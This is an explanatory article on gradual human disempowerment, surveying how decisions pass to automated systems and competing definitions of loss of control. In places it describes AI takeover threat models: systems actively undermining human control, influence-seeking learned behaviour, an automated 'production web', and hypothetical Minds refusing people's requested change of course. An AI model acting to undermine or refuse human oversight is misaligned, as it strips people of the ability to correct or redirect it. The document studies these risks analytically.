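# The passing of society's decisions to automated systems: how the risk is defined, measured and given thresholds

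## What it means for a decision to pass to an automated system

Governments, courts and large firms increasingly rely on automated systems, which are software, including artificial intelligence (AI), that produces a decision, carries it out or narrows the options. Such software picks out likely tax evaders, approves loans and trades shares, all of which people used to do. Some writers on catastrophic risk fear that many such changes, each small and sensible on its own, could leave people with no lasting say over their economy, culture and state, an outcome they call gradual disempowerment. Other researchers want to measure how far the process has gone, or to set a limit on it. All of them need to define when a decision has passed from people to a machine, which is difficult because most decisions have several parts, and software can take over one part while people keep the rest.

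### One benefit claim

When a tenant loses her job and claims housing benefit from a public office, somebody has to collect the facts about her income, savings and household. Somebody then has to work out from those facts whether she falls under the income limit, whether the figures agree with each other, and whether anything looks like fraud. The office then has to choose between paying, paying in part, refusing and asking for more evidence. Finally, it sends the money or a letter.

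Software can enter at any of these points. A program can pull the tenant's records from the tax authority, give her claim a fraud score, propose a refusal, or stop the payment and print the letter. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided automation in general into the same four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. They aimed to give engineers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An officer who used to interview tenants and now checks scores has a different job, and probably loses some of the skills of the old one.

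Automating the first stage can settle a decision even when a person makes the choice at the third stage and signs it. Suppose the tenant earned 3,000 a month from January to June and nothing since. The program that gathers her data divides the year's total of 18,000 by twelve and reports an income of 1,500 a month, which is above the limit of 1,200. An officer who carefully applies the rules in September will therefore refuse her, although she has no income at all.

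### From advice to action without notice

For the stage of selecting a decision, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-step scale that goes back to work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. Here it is with the benefit officer as the human:

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the officer decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
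| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the officer approves |
| 6 | Gives the officer a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the officer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the officer only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the officer only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the officer |

The steps are not equal in size. An officer who is off sick holds up the refusal at level 5, but at level 6 her absence lets it through. From level 7 upwards she can at best undo what has already happened, and with each step she is also less likely to know that there was something to undo. Level 3 may be a bigger step than it looks, because the program chooses which options she sees. If it leaves the emergency hardship payment off the short list, she can choose freely from the list and still never consider the option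 the tenant needed. Political scientists call this power over which options reach decision-makers "agenda control".

A coarser division, taken from the debate about military drones, places a human in the loop, on the loop or out of it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, a 2016 article about government by algorithm, the philosopher John Danaher applies it to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, software selects people for audit only when an official asks. With a human on the loop, it sorts through the data constantly and issues recommendations or even court summonses, and officials choose whether to act on them. With the human out of the loop, the whole process runs without officials. Danaher's real-world example of a fully automated bureaucratic system is a facial-recognition program that authorities in Massachusetts used to revoke driving licences.

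Both schemes describe only how a designer arranged the work. Danaher points out that someone in or on the loop may be unable to second-guess a system that relies on factors too complex for people to follow. More automation also need not mean less human control, although a ladder of levels suggests that it does. A level means little unless one knows which stage of the work it applies to. For example, a program that collects complete and correct income records without human help may leave the officer better able to decide than she was with a folder of payslips.

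### Who signs and who settles

A collective decision is a choice made for a group that binds or shapes its members, such as a law, a budget, a court ruling or a large investment. A decision on one housing claim is a small example. But an office that runs ten thousand claims through the same program has in effect adopted a policy, even if no council voted on it.

A decision involves two kinds of power, formal authority and influence. Formal authority belongs to whoever must sign for the decision to be valid. Influence belongs to whoever or whatever supplies the input that determines the outcome, and it can be tested by asking whether a different input would have changed the outcome. Suppose an officer signs a thousand of a program's recommendations in a month and alters three. The small number of changes proves little by itself, since the other 997 recommendations may have been right. The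 test is what she would have done with a wrong one. If she would have signed the opposite recommendation just as readily, the program determined the outcome and she had only formal authority.

The word "delegation" can hide this difference. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say that delegating is more than splitting up a task, because it also assigns authority and responsibility, and so brings in accountability for the result. That is a good standard for people who design a handover on purpose, but the benefit office never designed one. The officer is formally as responsible as she was ten years ago, and only the influence has moved to the system. To cover her case, delegation has to be defined more loosely, as letting an automated system make all or part of a decision that people used to make, whether or not anybody hands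 over authority.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which software delegates to people. In ride-hailing and logistics, software allocates and sequences the jobs and sets the performance measures, and human workers do the jobs. These workers hold little more than the last of the four stages. Counting the humans in a process can therefore mislead, because a driver who follows instructions counts the same as a manager who gives them.

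Courts mostly check that an official has signed a decision. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) observe that public agencies increasingly use AI to generate, interpret and execute policy, while the legal standards for delegation, giving reasons and judicial review are still tied to human officials. They propose treating certain advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because of the systems' function and without suggesting that they are persons. The legal observation seems sound and does not depend on this proposal. An official can give reasons for a refusal that a program produced, and those reasons may have nothing to do with how the program produced it.

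### Where the worry comes from

People worried about the gap between authority and influence long before modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) compared the users of intelligent machines to Roman slaveholders whose clever Greek slaves must often have run them. His main argument was that people may understand what a machine is doing too late to correct it, although many assumed they could correct a machine built by humans at any moment. He pointed to draughts-playing programs that learned from past games and could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and training. People could in principle understand these programs, but perhaps only long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. An off switch is not much help if people don't know when to use it. Wiener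 compared this problem to ataxia, a condition in which a patient has sound muscles but falls over because he gets no signal about the position of his limbs. Similarly, the owner of an automated bottle factory can stop it whenever he likes, but may still go bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

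A program can outpace people through volume much as it can through speed, even in a housing office, where a claim can wait a week. An officer who spends five minutes on each file gets through ninety in a working day of seven and a half hours. She can't keep up with a program that scores several thousand overnight, even if it isn't quick with any single tenant's file.

Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) raises a worry that applies even when machines are neither fast nor clever. The book surveys how thinkers from Marx to Mumford understood technology as a social force (Five Books, *Books by Langdon Winner*). It also describes "reverse adaptation", which an excerpt from Mars Hill Audio explains as the adjustment of human ends to fit the available technical means. Suppose a housing office exists to keep people in their homes, but its software is good at counting processing times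 and recovered overpayments. After some years the managers' targets follow those counts, then the training does, and eventually politicians argue about little else, though nobody decided to change the office's purpose. The trouble with the idea is that people also revise their aims for good reasons when a new tool shows them something, and from outside the two can look alike. Winner, a political theorist, might not have expected more data to help. He wrote, "What we lack is our bearings," contrasting bearings with well-verified facts. This matters for any attempt to measure the passing of decisions with a number, because someone has to choose the categories before the counting starts.

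Danaher moved the question to legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to coerce people. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people deal with each other, with the data and with the public. He uses the word neutrally and sets aside the scenario of computers seizing power. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it limits both. His illustration is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, even if books end up next to saucepans. The staff know what the arrangement is for, but they cannot find anything without the software. Danaher fears public administration could come to depend on algorithms in the same way, through a series of systems that each looked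 attractive when introduced.

Danaher argues that the tenant needs to know more than roughly that the program looks for people above the income limit. A state that treats its citizens as moral equals when it coerces them owes them a chance to examine and challenge the factors behind its decisions, though not every line of code. He accepts that people could in principle build systems open to such scrutiny, but doubts this will happen often. Trade secrets and official secrecy protect many systems, machine learning produces rules that even the programmers cannot always explain, and each new algorithm is built on older ones written by other people. He does not want to abolish the systems, however, because a short-staffed revenue agency may catch far more evasion with them, and a carefully built program might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do.

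Danaher's critics dispute the link between opacity and legitimacy. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity does damage only through the resulting violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense. The first claim has some force. A tenant who never learns why the office turned her down has lost her chance to appeal, and that loss is easier to identify than opacity in general. The claim also makes the comparison with human offices fairer, because many human officials have been opaque too. Even if Danaher is right, his conclusion falls short of catastrophe, because a government could lack legitimacy in his sense and still run the trains, pay benefits and be voted out at the next election.

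### Two meanings of concentration

No widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making, according to Moon and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, an April 2026 report from the American research institute RAND. They note that existing AI evaluations cover capabilities, safety and alignment (whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended), but not AI's effect on who makes decisions.

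"Concentration of decisions in machines" can mean that machines make a larger share of all decisions, or that the decisions gather in a small number of machines. For example, a hundred towns might each handle a thousand housing claims a year. If every town automates fully with its own program, machines settle all 100,000 claims, but no single program settles more than one in a hundred. If only twenty towns automate fully, but they all buy the same program, machines settle a fifth of the claims, all through that one program.

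Suppose one program in each country contains the faulty division by twelve. In the fully automated country, the error affects the thousand claims of a single town. In the other, it affects 20,000 claims, although most officers there still do their own work. Someone with Danaher's concerns will mind the fully automated country more, since nobody there takes part in deciding a claim. Someone who fears the reach of a single error or a single controller will mind the other more. The percentage of decisions that are automated would not distinguish these two concerns. Moon and Boudreaux propose measures that separate the make-up of the groups able to settle an outcome from how that power is spread among groups.

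In practice, the two can also merge unnoticed. A hundred programs from a hundred sellers are independent only if they don't share underlying components, and Danaher's remark about algorithms grafted onto other algorithms suggests that they often will share them. If all hundred run on one company's model, the first country has the same weakness as the second, at five times the scale.

Danaher considers the objection that the real power lies with the elites who design and commission the systems. He replies that the systems may outgrow even their designers' understanding, and that rule by a small group of experts would not be reassuring anyway. How much power these people have depends on the number of separate systems, which the share of automated decisions doesn't show. Whoever can edit the one program used in the twenty towns can change the outcome of 20,000 claims by the next morning, which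 would have been impossible with twenty offices full of clerks. A single program also makes mistakes easier to fix, since a council that discovers the division by twelve has to correct it only once.

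## What would be lost: competing definitions of human control

A council that finds and corrects the faulty division by twelve still seems to be in charge of its housing claims, even if its officers no longer decide any of them. Whether it has lost anything depends on what control means. Official texts on AI use the word to mean that people can steer the machine, change it and switch it off. Other authors mean people's control over their own affairs, which they could lose even if every machine follows its instructions.

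### Control over a system

Companies that fall under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models have to assess and reduce the risk of losing control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Code's definition, which concerns humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also quotes the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which defines loss of control as AI systems running "outside of anyone's control", with "no clear path to regaining control". If a company could not shut down one of its models on Monday but managed to on Thursday, that would be a loss of control under the Code, but probably not under the Safety Report, because the company had a way to regain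 control.

California's SB 53, a state law on the most capable models, lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers should identify, respond to and report, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note in a review for the research organisation Apollo Research. A duty to report suits events that have a date, and the housing office's incident would be hard to date. A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and covers, among other things, a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that includes a shop's chatbot that grants a refund against company policy.

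All of these definitions concern a particular model or system, and under them the council is clearly in control, since it can change or shut down its program at any time. The Safety Report does have a term for an office where nobody checks any more. Barrett and colleagues explain that in "passive" loss of control people stop exercising meaningful oversight, whereas in "active" loss the system itself undermines human control. But passive loss doesn't fit well with the idea that there is no way back, because an office that has stopped checking could start again next week.

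Barrett and colleagues use a definition from safety engineering, in which people have lost control of a system once it operates outside the limits that engineers have set for safety. This can happen even when each part behaves as its designers intended, so the definition suits a mixture of officials and software better than a search for one broken component would. But someone has to set the limits first, and it is much less clear who would do that for an economy than for a chemical plant, where engineers can do it.

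### From deviation to extinction

Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control in the AI literature, and definitions from other industries did not help. In cybersecurity, the term can mean unauthorised access to personal data, and in aviation it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path. The researchers therefore built their own two-axis scale. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on these axes, using economic impact as a proxy for both.

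The result has three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily, and its cost stays below the level at which US agencies treat an event as national. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The scale is meant partly to keep officials from raising undue alarm over a deviation.

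Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment, citing its "uncertain nature" in a footnote. That is a fair reason, since their method needs concrete scenarios with rough estimates of economic damage. But economic impact would be a poor measure of disempowerment anyway. If a country grows richer every year while its people have less and less say over it, there is no economic damage to plot. Even if the loss were permanent, the case would not fit the strict category, because everyone would still be alive.

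### Setting goals and reaching them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticise writers on loss of control for seldom defining control. They find that the literature, including the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, focuses on the machine, and they start instead from what people want to do. They define control as the ability to set goals that are "plausibly attainable" and "not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, or a lottery, because no honest player can win it reliably.

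A person, a company, a government or a loose community such as mathematicians can set the goals. An AI system could too, if its behaviour were goal-directed enough. Each needs some system for reaching its goals, made up of people, rules or machines. Chin and colleagues then set four conditions for being in control.

The most basic part of human control is the ability to set and change goals. Goals form a hierarchy, from ideals through strategic and tactical goals to operational ones. Failing at a lower-level goal matters less if someone can respond at a higher level, as when a person who fails to get one job applies for another. Chin and colleagues worry about organisations that let AI write their strategies, because such software tends to aim at measurable things like revenue growth. An organisation that adopts the software's goals may drift away from its own values without making any clearly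 wrong decision.

Control also requires a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening in which each round of sensing detects the effects of the last intervention. The housing office's loop failed at sensing, when the program reported an income the tenant no longer had.

The loop must also have enough capacity. Chin and colleagues use W. Ross Ashby's term from cybernetics, "requisite variety", for the requirement that a system's range of responses match the range of disturbances it will meet. A heating system that copes with mild winters but fails in a blizzard lacks requisite variety, as does a thermostat that takes the temperature once a year. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, since a powerful boiler that never runs at full power is no better than a weak one. The payments company Klarna had a problem with capacity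 when it automated customer service. By its own account, its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in the first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Service then became much worse in unusual cases, and the company committed to hiring people again.

The remaining condition is goal alignment. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if it puts the other at risk. The goals of the parts have to align with those of the whole only where they affect each other. A delivery company needs its driver to want to arrive on time, but it need not care whether he is learning the guitar. Alignment often reduces flexibility. For example, strict rules for drivers also limit what they can do when a road is closed.

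Someone can meet these conditions without controlling every detail, as a shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. In the formal version, Chin and colleagues assign a yes or a no to each pairing of a goal with a system for reaching it, so someone can be in control of one goal and not of another, even when one is part of the other. For example, the delivery company controls whether the parcels arrive, but the driver controls how he takes the bend. Asking whether humans are in control therefore requires specifying which humans and at what level.

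Under this definition, people can also lose control without any machine gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court, the judges can no longer do their job, even though no machine has taken it over. But the definition is very wide. Chin and colleagues accept that people who miss trains and governments that lose elections have also lost some control. On its own, the definition would be met too often to serve as a useful warning. Chin and colleagues are concerned with whether people can recover.

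Humanity as a whole is hard to fit into a definition of control because it has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people through markets, culture and competing ideas. Chin and colleagues still think humanity can be in control, in the sense that people can collectively set and change the goals that shape their future. They give the example of the ozone layer. People noticed that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the ban allowed the layer to begin recovering. Humanity would often lose control slowly, through the build-up of local delegations, many of them rational. Chin and colleagues connect this with work on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues, who describe people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

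They see signs of trouble with several of their conditions. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the market in which businesses buy access to language models, so mistakes once scattered among many human decision-makers could start to coincide. Humanity's goals may also be shifting. In a 2023 field experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X, switching on the algorithmic feed moved people towards more conservative positions, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed.

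That experiment points to a difficulty in the definition. Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer a group's goals from its behaviour, because a field like mathematics never declared any. But if software changes what people want, the observer will find that they are getting what they want. Chin and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the goals that emerge with the ideals people would choose. That seems the right comparison, but nobody has a list of those ideals, and whoever draws one up has to take sides.

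### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales starts from the idea of power. He writes about takeover, in which AI systems seize power, but the losses he distinguishes could also arise if people gradually delegated decisions to those systems.

Domination is illegitimate power over someone, where power over people means being able to get them to do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach has a lot of power over a team, but does not dominate the players if they consent and the coach uses that power for their good. Some philosophers hold that the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination. Bales thinks AI systems in charge of crucial military and economic systems would plausibly dominate people in this weaker sense even if they never used their power, so he focuses on power they do use.

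Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and it could happen even if people lived in great comfort. Bales imagines that humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity would have no say in most of what happened.

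Bales measures the loss against the influence humans would otherwise have had, so losing a galaxy that nobody ever had still counts as an enormous loss. He leaves open whether it counts as disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on how bad it would be. He is stricter than Chin and colleagues about changes in what people want. If AI systems steered civilisation by shaping human beliefs and preferences, Bales would not call that disenfranchisement, although he thinks it raises similar issues.

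### When a loss is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a much stricter definition. They speak of permanent human disempowerment only if humanity permanently loses both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it. Delegation, dependence or a temporary loss of control does not meet this condition by itself. People need a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, but they need not supervise every action or understand every component.

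Sienicki and Sienicki keep people's present influence apart from their chances of losing it forever. They write H(t) for effective human influence at time t, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for strong. For a given hazardous process F, they write Q for the probability that people avoid permanent loss:

Q = P(no permanent loss of influence | F)

A country under foreign occupation may have an H near 0 but a high Q, if its allies are winning the war. A prosperous democracy that hands one ministry after another to software it cannot replace may have a high H but a low Q. H and Q are conceptual shorthand, and nobody has a calibrated scale for H.

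The same care is needed in adding up risks. Let E be any existential outcome, which for Sienicki and Sienicki means extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent disempowerment. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused with the help of AI, and let Q_cat be the probability of avoiding E if C happens. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without C)

In an invented example, if the chance of such a catastrophe is 10 per cent and humanity would avoid every existential outcome in 95 per cent of those cases, the first term is 0.5 per cent. If the chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe is 3 per cent, the total is 3.5 per cent, seven times the estimate of an analyst who looked only at catastrophes.

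The permanence condition keeps the term from applying to every office that buys software, but nobody can observe permanence directly. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by some date does not prove it, because one must also explain why recovery would remain out of reach. Their definition works well for sorting possible futures but is less useful to a government deciding whether to automate one more ministry, since conclusive evidence may come only after it is too late to act.

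### Human rulers and human extinction

AI could also strip most people of power without passing it to machines. Bales mentions that a group of humans might use AI systems to seize power for themselves, but he treats this as a separate problem because his definition of disenfranchisement counts even a single dictator's control as human influence over civilisation. Official definitions have the same gap, since a dictator's AI police would not be outside "anyone's control". Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence is distributed among people. Chin and colleagues do better here because they ask who is in control, as do Moon and Boudreaux, who tie agency to membership of groups able to settle an outcome. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to that literature, rates extreme concentration of power as the more likely danger.

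Extinction is easier to distinguish from the other outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Extinction would almost certainly end human influence, though Bales allows that machines might carry out a plan humans left behind. Disempowerment does not imply extinction, but it could make it more likely, because many important decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity survives, and disenfranchisement would remove that protection.

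### An adviser, a utopia, a bank and an autopilot

The definitions lead to different conclusions about four hard cases. Two of the cases involve no machine, so applying the EU Code to them requires imagining software in place of the ruler's adviser and the central bankers.

| Case | EU Code | Chin and colleagues | Bales | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler always follows her adviser | No loss if she can dismiss him | Loss if she can no longer set goals or notice failure | Domination if his power over her is illegitimate | No permanent loss while she can realistically replace him |
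| Contented people in a society run by AI | Loss | Individuals keep control of their lives, humanity loses it | Disenfranchisement without incapacitation | Permanent loss if nobody could realistically restore human influence |
| An independent central bank | Parliament can modify but not direct it | Parliament gives up the means and keeps the goal | No loss | No loss while the law can change |
| An aircraft autopilot | No loss while the crew can disengage it | No loss while the crew can also fly the aircraft | No loss | No loss |

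The ruler's case is harder than it looks because two very different queens could behave in the same way. One has checked her adviser's work for twenty years and would dismiss him if he proposed a foolish war. The other cannot follow his reasoning and would approve the war. Under the EU Code's wording, neither has lost control, since either could dismiss him. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, only the second queen has lost it, because her control loop can no longer detect a mistake. If the adviser never errs, the two reigns will leave identical records. The record of the housing officer who signed a thousand recommendations and altered three could likewise have come from either kind of overseer.

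The contented people come from Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels about the Culture, a society of plenty run by artificial Minds. In a simplified version of the novels, its citizens have no say in its course, but they live so well that there would be nothing to record on Apollo's scale. Some authors whom Barrett and colleagues cite regard losing control of an AI as a psychological harm in itself, but contented citizens do not feel it. Whether the Minds dominate them depends on what makes power legitimate. If acting for people's benefit is enough, the Minds resemble Bales's coach, although the coach's players could leave the team.

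*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI could turn out very well if the AI is aligned. It says that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could even increase people's effective control of their situation. Chin and colleagues' definition allows for this, because people who want peace and health might reach those goals more reliably with the Minds' help. But the definition also requires that people can change their goals. Citizens keep a good deal of control if the Minds would carry out a change of direction they asked for. If the Minds would refuse, people live well only for as long as the Minds see fit. The word "aligned" covers both arrangements, and most of the disagreement is probably about which one people have in mind.

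Giving up control can be a way of keeping it, as with a central bank. Parliament sets a goal such as low inflation and forbids ministers to interfere with interest rates, because it expects that they would undermine the goal before an election. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which more control in one area tends to mean less in another. Replacing the bankers with a program would not change this if parliament could still amend the law. But Sienicki and Sienicki's condition does not settle how hard a way back may become before it is no longer "realistic". The European Central Bank's independence, for example, rests on treaties that can be changed only if every member state agrees. That has happened before and could happen again, though not easily.

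A useful definition of loss of control would not count ordinary use of an autopilot as a loss. The crew choose the destination and can switch the autopilot off. It also helps prevent loss of control in the aviation sense, because it keeps the aircraft on its flight path. But suppose the crew have forgotten how to fly by hand and enter a storm the autopilot cannot handle. They can still switch it off, so the EU Code's condition still holds, but they would then crash the aircraft themselves. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the crew already lacked requisite variety before the storm.

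### Markets, companies and bureaucracies

A sceptic may question whether any of this is new, since no individual sets the price of bread. A ministry can refuse a claim that every official in it would like to pay, and a company can pursue shareholder value although few of its employees care about it. Chin and colleagues say that companies can "want" things in a functional sense, and that the potential for losing control has long existed. They mention the argument that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. They also discuss Watson and Brezovec, who consider control a fantasy because outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it.

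Chin and colleagues reply that Watson and Brezovec's alternative to control looks much like control. Someone who observes how a system works and shapes its conditions until it tends towards the desired result is steering it, if imperfectly. A delivery company steers its drivers this way when it offers a bonus for punctuality. The reply is convincing within its limits, and it clarifies the supposed loss. People never had full command, so the influence they could lose is partial and indirect.

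Another reply is that markets, companies and bureaucracies still run on people. Prices respond to what people buy, and an order from a ministry takes effect when clerks carry it out. Those clerks can refuse, resign, strike, leak a document or quietly bend a rule for a tenant in trouble, so they can restrain the institution even if nobody designed it that way. Chin and colleagues note that employees also fill gaps in their instructions with common sense and unstated norms, such as not embarrassing the company, and that AI systems often lack both.

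Human staff do not always restrain the institutions they work for. People staffed the cruellest bureaucracies in history, and most of them did as they were told. A driver who takes every instruction from an app already has little room to object. But this does little to support the sceptic's case. If institutions are hard to control when people do the work, there is little reason to expect them to become easier to control when software replaces those people. Software could still be a better safeguard in some offices, since a program with a firm rule against unlawful refusals might stop more of them than tired clerks do. Its developers, a much smaller group than the clerks, would then decide what counts as unlawful.

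## The argument that gradual delegation could end in catastrophe

Clerks who can refuse an order or bend a rule hold their ministry back a little, and most large institutions depend on people like them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, base an argument for catastrophe on this dependence. They think that economies, states and cultures treat people fairly well largely because these systems cannot run without people. AI could end the dependence even if no machine ever plots against anyone and every program does what its owner asked. Their argument comes down to five premises:

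1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, partly because they need human labour and thought.
2. AI could supply that labour and thought, so these systems would need people much less.
3. Firms and governments that keep people in place would lose ground to rivals that replace them.
4. A loss of human influence in the economy, in culture or in the state would make losses elsewhere more likely.
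5. The combined loss could become permanent, and people might then be unable to secure even their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions give people what they want, not that present societies are just. They mention human trafficking as a market that human demand sustains.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a slow catastrophe in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Machine learning is good at reaching measurable goals, but many things people care about are hard to measure. For example, a city might train software to reduce reported crimes, and the software might succeed by discouraging reports. If society hands more and more of its decisions to such systems, the figures will improve while the conditions they are meant to track get worse. Christiano also feared that training would produce patterns of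 behaviour that expand their own influence and could eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, focused more on interactions among many systems. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* describes processes that would continue even if particular firms or machines dropped out, because others would replace them. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a "production web", in which companies automate their internal work to move faster, and then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. Eventually the companies supply one another with everything they need. Since they no longer have human workers or human customers, they have no business reason to protect people, and in the end they become harmful. The scenario only works if the companies don't depend on people even indirectly, as an automated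 steelworks does when its steel ends up in family cars.

In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent probability that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence in a way that leads to human extinction, perhaps through pollution, exhausted resources or war. This is a personal judgement, and it is far higher than most other estimates in this debate.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe comes through one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one builds up through smaller damage to security, the economy and political life, until a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment also builds up slowly, but a country could go through the whole process without such a shock or any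 other identifiable moment of crisis.

### Why institutions serve people

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour, a share that has stayed stable for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show that people are both the main buyers and the main suppliers. People sometimes steer the economy on purpose, for instance by striking or boycotting a company, but most of the steering is unplanned. A company that wants workers has to pay them, and they spend the money on things they want.

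States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make states more inclusive and responsive, and Kulveit and colleagues support his argument with the example of countries that depend on oil revenue. A government with enough oil revenue still needs people, for example as prison guards, but it can leave most citizens untaxed and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so it has less reason to listen to everyone else.

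Culture has a cruder safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. This has limited the damage that even terrible ideas can do, but the limit would no longer hold if machines could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers.

But many countries already spend a great deal on pensioners and severely disabled people, who supply little labour. A defender of the premise can reply that pensioners vote in countries where other people still do the work, and so benefit from institutions that the need for workers helped to create. Norway is harder to reconcile with the premise, because it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one for more than fifty years since. This suggests that states may need their people more to build good institutions than to keep them. But Norway still needs its people for nearly everything except its oil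 revenue, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need them at all.

A state that needs its people may also treat them worse than the premise suggests, moulding them before it gives them a say. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, who argues that rulers often built schools to make a rebellious population obedient.

### Whether AI differs from earlier machines

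Looms, washing machines and calculators took over much human work, yet most people in industrial countries gained wealth and political rights over the same period. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this was possible because each machine could do so little. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum is needed. Workers who lost one task could therefore move to another that machines could not do. Following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, they expect AI to compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave displaced workers with few other tasks to move to.

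Rising wages would not refute the argument that gradual delegation could end in catastrophe. The argument includes a simple model, inspired by simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages grow at first, plausibly because machines make everything else cheap and the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck, and workers could still be better off halfway through the transition. Later, too many workers compete for too few tasks, and wages collapse before automation is complete.

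A sceptic would dispute the model's assumption that the last human tasks disappear. People may still want a human teacher or judge even if a machine does the job better, and a law can require one. The long stability of labour's share of output can't show whether those tasks will remain, because it reflects only machines that left people plenty to do. It does give some reason for caution about the assumption, since observers of earlier machines also wrongly predicted that work would run out.

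### Competition and the pace of adoption

Competition could push firms to replace people even if many would prefer to keep them. Suppose two insurers each earn 5 per policy, and letting software settle claims without human review would save 8 per policy. An insurer that drops its reviewers can cut its price by 6 and still earn 7 per policy. If the other matches that price and keeps its reviewers, it loses 1 per policy. It then has to drop them too, find customers who will pay extra for human judgement, or close.

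Kulveit and colleagues see several further pressures. Minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions make human workers more expensive, and few comparable rules apply to software. Once a job looks likely to disappear, employers stop training people for it and young people stop learning it, so the available workers become less skilled before the machine is ready. Governments fear falling behind other states, and may prefer software to officials who take bribes or build their own power bases. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from each other.

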